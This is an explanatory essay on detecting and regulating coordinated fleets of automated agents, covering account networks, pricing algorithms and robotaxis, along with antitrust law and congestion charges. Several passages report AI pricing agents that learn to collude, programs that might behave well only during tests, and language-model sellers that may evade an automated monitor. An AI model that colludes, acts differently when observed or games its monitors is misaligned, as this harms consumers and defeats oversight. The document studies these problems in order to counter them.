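Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few accounts belong to a fleet. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) cites earlier research on social media data with roughly one coordinated account for every thousand ordinary ones. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to one operator. A timing test that catches 90% of the operator's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 of the operator's accounts and 9,990 others.

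| | Accounts | Flagged for timing | Also share a payment card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's accounts | 1,000 | 900 | 450 |
| Other accounts | 999,000 | 9,990 | 10 |

After the timing test, only about one flagged account in 12 belongs to the operator. The last column adds a second test, which looks for a payment card used by several accounts. Half of the operator's accounts share a card, compared with one in a thousand of the others. Of the accounts flagged by both tests, 98% belong to the operator, but together the tests miss more than half of its accounts.

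This improvement depends on the two signs being independent. If most of the people wrongly flagged by the timing test were customers of one reseller, half of those flagged might also share its payment card. The second test would then help little, leaving about 5,000 innocent accounts alongside the operator's 450.

Comparing accounts in pairs can also produce more false matches than true ones. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so if one in a million unrelated pairs matches by chance, there will be about 50 false matches. An operator with ten accounts produces only 45 true ones. But the true matches all connect the same ten accounts, while the false ones are scattered across the platform. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) recommends looking for clusters in the whole network of matches, because each account may seem harmless on its own.

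People with a common interest can also form clusters. Fans of one band may share the same links within minutes of a concert announcement. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* also shows that coordinated accounts aren't necessarily automated, so proof that people are typing the messages doesn't rule out a common controller.

Researchers have no natural cut-off for deciding when accounts are suspiciously similar. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) counts two accounts as coordinated if their similarity is above 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers call this cut-off arbitrary, though they found similar results with others. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes telling authentic from inauthentic coordination as a still largely unsolved problem.

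### What access to the operator would add

An operator's records could settle many of these questions directly. A dispatch log shows where each fleet car went, and an account list shows which accounts the operator runs. Hartline and colleagues suggest that vendors' pricing programs could record the costs that sellers enter. An auditor with those records would be less likely to pass a seller by mistake after allowing for too high a cost.

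An auditor can also examine a program without reading its code. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) suppose that an auditor can query two sellers' finished programs to find what they would charge after any pair of prices. If each seller has three possible prices, there are nine pairs. The auditor draws an arrow from each pair to the pair the programs would charge next.

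In one competitive example, all nine arrows lead straight to the pair in which both sellers charge the low price. In a collusive example, both sellers normally charge the high price. Seven of the other eight pairs lead first to the low prices, which act as a punishment, and from there back to the high ones. The auditor can recognise this detour without knowing the sellers' costs, demand or even which prices are high.

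Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the idea on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each. Three measures of the detour correlated with the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers earned, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The measures are a useful warning sign but far from proof, and the programs were all simulated.

The method also fails to detect punishments that never end. If one price cut makes both programs charge the low price forever, most arrows lead to the low price, as they would under competition. In the game with three prices, 27 of the 28 stable outcomes that the method classes as competitive contain a hidden threat of this kind.

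Full access to the code has limits too. Hartline and colleagues point out that experts need a lot of time to examine code, that firms may lose trade secrets, and that the code of a large neural network reveals little about how it will behave. Tests on invented market data can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations in which a program may run. A program could also behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when their emissions were measured.

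Reading the written objective may not help either. Each of Calvano and colleagues' programs had only its own seller's profit as a goal, yet they learned to keep prices high. An auditor who read only that goal would have found nothing suspicious, but a record of the programs' prices and responses would have shown the pattern.

Even when an operator opens its records, outside data can help check their accuracy. The traffic theorem may be more useful for this than for finding hidden fleets, since an operator could supply the facts about its fleet that a city would otherwise lack. If a company reported a selfish fleet of 300 cars on the commuting roads, the city could calculate from its own counts that 83 of them should be on A. If the company's log showed 150 there, at least one of the log, the stated objective, the reported fleet size and the city's travel-time formulas would have to be wrong.

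## Which rules reach a fleet under one operator, and what could be added?

Two landlords who agree to charge $1,800 for an apartment break US antitrust law, but one landlord who owns both buildings can usually charge the same rent legally. The law against price-fixing covers agreements between separate parties, so it doesn't cover a single operator coordinating its own fleet. Laws on monopolies, market manipulation, contracts and road safety still apply to that operator, but most of the new laws on pricing software don't.

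### A company can't conspire with itself

The leading US case is *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld owned Regal, a maker of steel tubing. When a former Regal executive founded a rival, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the firm due to supply the rival's tubing mill. The supplier cancelled the order, and the rival opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded about $2.5 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

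The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns can't conspire under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they always have a single interest. The Court compared them to a team of horses under one driver. The comparison fits a fleet under one operator even better, because its cars aren't companies.

The majority acknowledged that this leaves a "gap". A single firm with the market power of two can restrain trade as much as the two could together. The judges thought Congress had a good reason to leave the gap, since firms might compete less hard if courts reviewed every decision they made for reasonableness.

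Section 2 of the Sherman Act still forbids a single firm from monopolising a market or trying to, and the Federal Trade Commission Act also applies. Independence Tube had accused Copperweld of attempted monopolisation but dropped that claim before trial. However, US law lets even a monopolist charge high prices if it gained its position lawfully.

How an operator got its fleet also matters. In a 1947 case, one man controlled taxi companies in four cities, and most of the companies had once been independent. The Copperweld majority read the case as being about illegal takeovers, which later common ownership can't excuse. A robotaxi company that bought its rivals could face a similar challenge, but one that grows by ordering new cars takes over no competitor, so there is no merger to review.

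Many other laws do not require an agreement. Securities regulators can accuse a single trader of manipulation, as India's did with Jane Street. A company is also responsible for its chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds.

### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16729*).

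The law bans the use or supply of such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also bans users and vendors from coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. The second ban is more important because it covers pressure on a single client, even if the clients have no agreement with each other.

California's amended antitrust law doesn't define coercion. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a law firm's guide, cites a state senate committee that described coercion as imposing negative consequences on someone who refuses a recommended price. Courts will have to decide whether making a manager justify every refusal counts as coercion.

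Under the law, "price" includes what a company pays independent contractors, and "commercial term" includes how much a firm supplies. The law could therefore apply if two ride-hailing companies let one program set their drivers' pay or decide how many cars to send out. It also has no exemption for public data, although RealPage's federal settlement lets that company use such data.

Assembly Bill 325 also makes it easier to start an antitrust case. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently, according to *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter to petrol sellers from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight. This could help customers, because the best evidence of an agreement is usually in the companies' own files, which customers can demand only if the judge lets the case continue. Cleary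 Gottlieb doubts that the new standard differs much from the federal one.

In June 2026, seven months after the letter, consumers sued petrol sellers under California's antitrust law. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* reports that they accuse the sellers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to Kalibrate, a software vendor. The defendants include Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026).

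New York's law covers only housing but goes further. Since December 2025 it has barred vendors from operating or licensing software that coordinates landlords. FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* reproduces the landlord provision, which treats following such software's recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" as an unlawful agreement. Tenants therefore don't have to prove that the landlords agreed with each other, which the hotel guests in Las Vegas couldn't do.

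Multifamily Dive (2026) reports that RealPage asked a federal court in November 2025 to block the law, and that New York's attorney general asked the court in January to dismiss the case. The attorney general argued in a February filing that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and doesn't restrict protected speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

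Neither state's law is likely to help tenants whose landlord owns both buildings. In New York, software that relies on one landlord's own data is generally safe, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). California's law covers only algorithms with at least two users. It doesn't specify whether two subsidiaries of one company count as two users, but a court that followed *Copperweld* would probably treat them as one.

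### A law on single firms

California's COMPETE Act (Assembly Bill 1776), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids a single firm to monopolise a market as a seller or as a buyer, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* (2026). The ban on monopolies by buyers could matter to ride-hailing drivers, who may have only one or two platforms to work for.

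An earlier version of the bill would have forbidden unreasonable restraints of trade by a single firm, even if the firm had no monopoly. This ban would have come closest to closing the gap that Copperweld left, but the state senate removed it. The government must now prove that a firm has "substantial market power", and only the attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the new provisions. Opponents had argued that the earlier version gave firms too little guidance about what was illegal.

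Some of the bill's biggest supporters see the result as a hollow victory, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). In *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth*, the American Economic Liberties Project objects that a monopolist may now defend harm in one market by pointing to benefits in another. For example, a robotaxi company could answer a complaint about drivers' pay with evidence of cheaper rides.

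### Europe

The European Union relies mainly on its general competition law to deal with shared software. Article 101 of its founding treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system had told travel agencies that it was capping their online discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court ruled that agencies that knew of the message and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice.

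Article 101 has the same gap as US law, because a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls count as one business. But Article 102 bars dominant firms from imposing unfair prices, so an EU regulator can object to a high price in itself. Germany goes further, and since 2023 its competition authority has been able to investigate a whole industry and order changes where competition isn't working, even if no firm has broken the law.

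### How financial rules count accounts

Financial regulators often look at who controls an account, so they don't need to prove an agreement. US rules limit how many futures contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities. Under section 150.4 of the commodity regulations, a trader must add together its positions in all the accounts it controls, and generally those in which it owns at least 10%. If the limit is 1,000 contracts, a firm can't hold 1,200 by dividing them among three subsidiaries.

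The same section treats people who act under an "expressed or implied" agreement as one trader. It also requires anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add those positions together. Such accounts resemble a fleet, in which many agents follow one policy. Partly owned companies can be exempt if they trade independently.

The EU also requires trading venues to be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one and who was responsible. If hundreds of orders go wrong at once, an investigator can use this information to check whether they came from one program. It is less useful for finding rival firms that bought the same software, because each firm labels its own algorithms.

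These methods work in finance because brokers and exchanges have to know who their customers are. A poker site that knows only usernames couldn't apply them until it had checked who was behind each account.

### What road regulators can demand

A robotaxi company needs permits, so a regulator can set conditions without proving a conspiracy. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is one example. In August 2023, after several crashes, the same agency asked Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its San Francisco fleet and run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

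Central control also lets officials instruct a whole fleet. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a robotaxi company a message marking an area to avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay out. Officials could not expect thousands of separate drivers to obey such an order that quickly.

These powers mainly concern safety and traffic law. They give regulators little basis to act against a fleet that drives safely and legally but adds a few seconds to everyone else's trip.

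### Registers and disclosure

A register could list who operates each fleet, how many agents it has and where they work. Its main purpose would be to expose hidden control, such as one person bidding under several names. Dishonest operators wouldn't register, but a regulator could punish them for that without proving they had harmed anyone. The main drawbacks are paperwork and lost privacy, so it makes sense to exempt people who run only a few accounts.

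For robotaxis, a register would be most useful if it showed how many cars serve each part of a city, because a citywide total is little help in judging a fleet's effect on traffic. The operator might reasonably ask the city to keep the local figures from its competitors.

New York already requires a simple disclosure from single operators. If a business advertises prices that an algorithm set using customers' personal data, it must add: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A retail trade group argued that the requirement violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal court dismissed the case in October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* reports that the judge considered the disclosure factual.

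Customers who read that sentence still don't know whether they are paying more than other people. The law also wouldn't cover price tests like Instacart's if the company really assigned prices at random. A low refund offer in a private chat probably falls outside it too, since nobody advertises that offer as a price.

A city could instead require operators to disclose their fleets' objectives, or forbid them to slow other drivers down on purpose. Such a ban would place little burden on honest operators, but it would be hard to enforce, because a small malicious fleet can behave like a selfish one and a written objective may reveal little about what a program will do. Psarou and colleagues propose evaluating the routing algorithms themselves with the help of machine-learning researchers, which would be more informative but would require expertise that few cities have.

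### Charging for congestion

A congestion charge makes drivers or operators pay for the delay they cause others. Suppose everyone on the two commuting roads values an hour at $18. If every car pays $2 to use A, traffic settles at the optimum of 597 cars there, because the 12.1-minute trip plus the charge then costs as much as the 18.8-minute trip by B.

Charging only the fleet works less well. The table shows the average trip in minutes, assuming that independents care only about time and money.

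| Fleet share | No charge | Fleet pays for the delay it causes independents | Every car pays $2 to use A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.4 | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| 30% | 16.4 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 15.6 | 14.8 | 14.8 |

When the fleet's share is 10%, the charge moves all its cars onto B, but independents take their places on A. The city therefore gains nothing from charging only a small fleet. In these examples, a charge on everyone works at any fleet size.

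But people notice the $2 charge more than the shorter trip. With the charge counted as time, everyone's trip is now equivalent to 18.8 minutes, up from 16.4. They are better off only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they value. The city collects about $1,194 each morning, or $1.19 per commuter, which is worth four minutes.

A charge could also discourage empty trips, which are unaffected by the choice of route. The city would have to charge for distance or time on the road, because a per-passenger fee wouldn't apply to empty cars.

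### Caps and mixed software

In the simulations with imperfect drivers, small selfish fleets slowed independent drivers down, while large ones saved them time. Capping a fleet's share at 10% would therefore keep it at a size that harms other drivers. The cap could also keep riders in human-driven cars, which crash more often.

Caps make more sense as a limit on correlated failure. In the power-cut example, 30 employees couldn't keep up with requests from 800 cars, but they could have handled 330. A cap of 330 cars would prevent the backlog, but so would having 73 employees, or software that needs no confirmation. A regulator could instead require the operator to show that it can get every car moving in a citywide power cut, and let the operator choose how.

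Requiring different software in different parts of a fleet would also make large failures less likely. If half of a thousand cars ran one program and half ran an unrelated one, a sign that one program misread would affect 500 cars instead of all of them. Such failures would happen about twice as often, though, so the average number of mistakes would stay about the same.

The fleet's average safety would get worse if one program were less safe than the other. If one had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and the other had 80% fewer, moving half of the fleet to the second would mean two and a half times as many serious crashes. Each program would also gain experience on only half as many trips. Trying an update on a few cars first is cheaper than running two programs and catches some of the same faults, although it doesn't help with a fault that every version shares.

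In markets, the purpose of mixed software would be to weaken tacit collusion, but the experiments with language models suggest that it often wouldn't.

### Public rules with penalties

Regulators could also write rules that agents can read, with automatic penalties for breaking them. *Institutional AI* tested this in simulated markets where two language models decided how much of several goods to produce. Without rules, such sellers may divide the market by specialising in different goods, so each faces less competition.

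The researchers compared three versions of the market and ran each 90 times. The first had no rules, and the second had a ban on collusion written into the models' instructions. The third had a public rulebook listing the evidence that would count against a seller, the penalties and the ways to return to good standing. One program looked for this evidence in the market results, and another imposed the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the sellers' decisions directly.

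Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules (45 runs) and 5.6% of the runs with penalties (five runs). A written ban alone did not reliably reduce it, so companies may not be able to prevent collusion just by adding a sentence to a model's instructions.

The enforcer in this experiment had the great advantage of seeing every market result and being able to punish sellers immediately. Sellers may also have learned to avoid the patterns it looked for without necessarily competing. In a real market, an automatic penalty could hit a firm that specialises because it is good at making one product.

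Such penalties could in principle apply to a single operator, because they depend on what happens in the market rather than on proof of an agreement. But they would then face the objection in Copperweld that punishing firms for restraining trade on their own may discourage competition.

### When independents organise

Independents can also act together, but US law may restrict this. A company with ten driverless cars can set a minimum of $10 per trip for all of them, but ten drivers who work as independent contractors risk a price-fixing case if they agree on the same minimum.

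Yet some bargains are possible only if drivers act together. In the earlier example, a platform earned $250 an hour with its five driverless cars in the city centre and $200 in the residential area. The ten human drivers together earned $150 an hour in the first case and $300 in the second. If they paid the platform $100 an hour to move its cars, both sides would be $50 an hour better off, and ten more customers an hour would get a ride. A single driver gains only $15 an hour from the move, which is too little to cover the platform's loss of $50.

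In 2015, Seattle tried to let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that state law didn't protect the scheme from antitrust claims about pay. Massachusetts voters approved a statewide system in 2024, and California passed its own law in 2025. States can shield such bargaining from federal antitrust law if they clearly authorise and actively supervise it.

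Drivers have also coordinated without a union. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at an airport near Washington, DC, were switching off their ride-hailing apps together for a minute or two. The apparent shortage led the apps to charge passengers more. An organised group of independents can therefore harm bystanders and customers too.

Commuters who organised would have trouble holding their group together. Suppose the 900 independents on the two roads all followed one app that minimised their average travel time, while the company sent its hundred cars wherever was quickest. The independents would save an average of 79 seconds each, but the company's cars would save almost four minutes. Any commuter the app sent down B could save nearly six minutes by ignoring it.

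### The case for waiting

The main argument against early regulation is that it could lose the gains from coordination. In the simulated commute with half of the cars under new control, independent drivers had quicker trips when one company coordinated those cars than when each car looked for its own quickest route. A city that banned central routing to protect independent drivers would add more than a minute and a half to their trips.

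Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. A large operator can afford lawyers, audits and a spare program more easily than a newcomer. If the newcomer gives up, passengers lose the competition that might have kept fares down.

There is also little evidence for some of the harms. Nobody has documented a robotaxi fleet that routes itself at other drivers' expense, and today's fleets are probably too small for their routing to matter. A city that waits may learn which problems are real before it pays to prevent them. The argument for waiting is much weaker for failures that block streets or endanger road crews, because these have already happened.

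Jamróz and colleagues, by contrast, see the fleets' small size as a chance to design the market before operators have much influence on traffic. Waiting would also make the fleets' effects harder to measure if nobody records travel times and drivers' pay before the fleets grow large.
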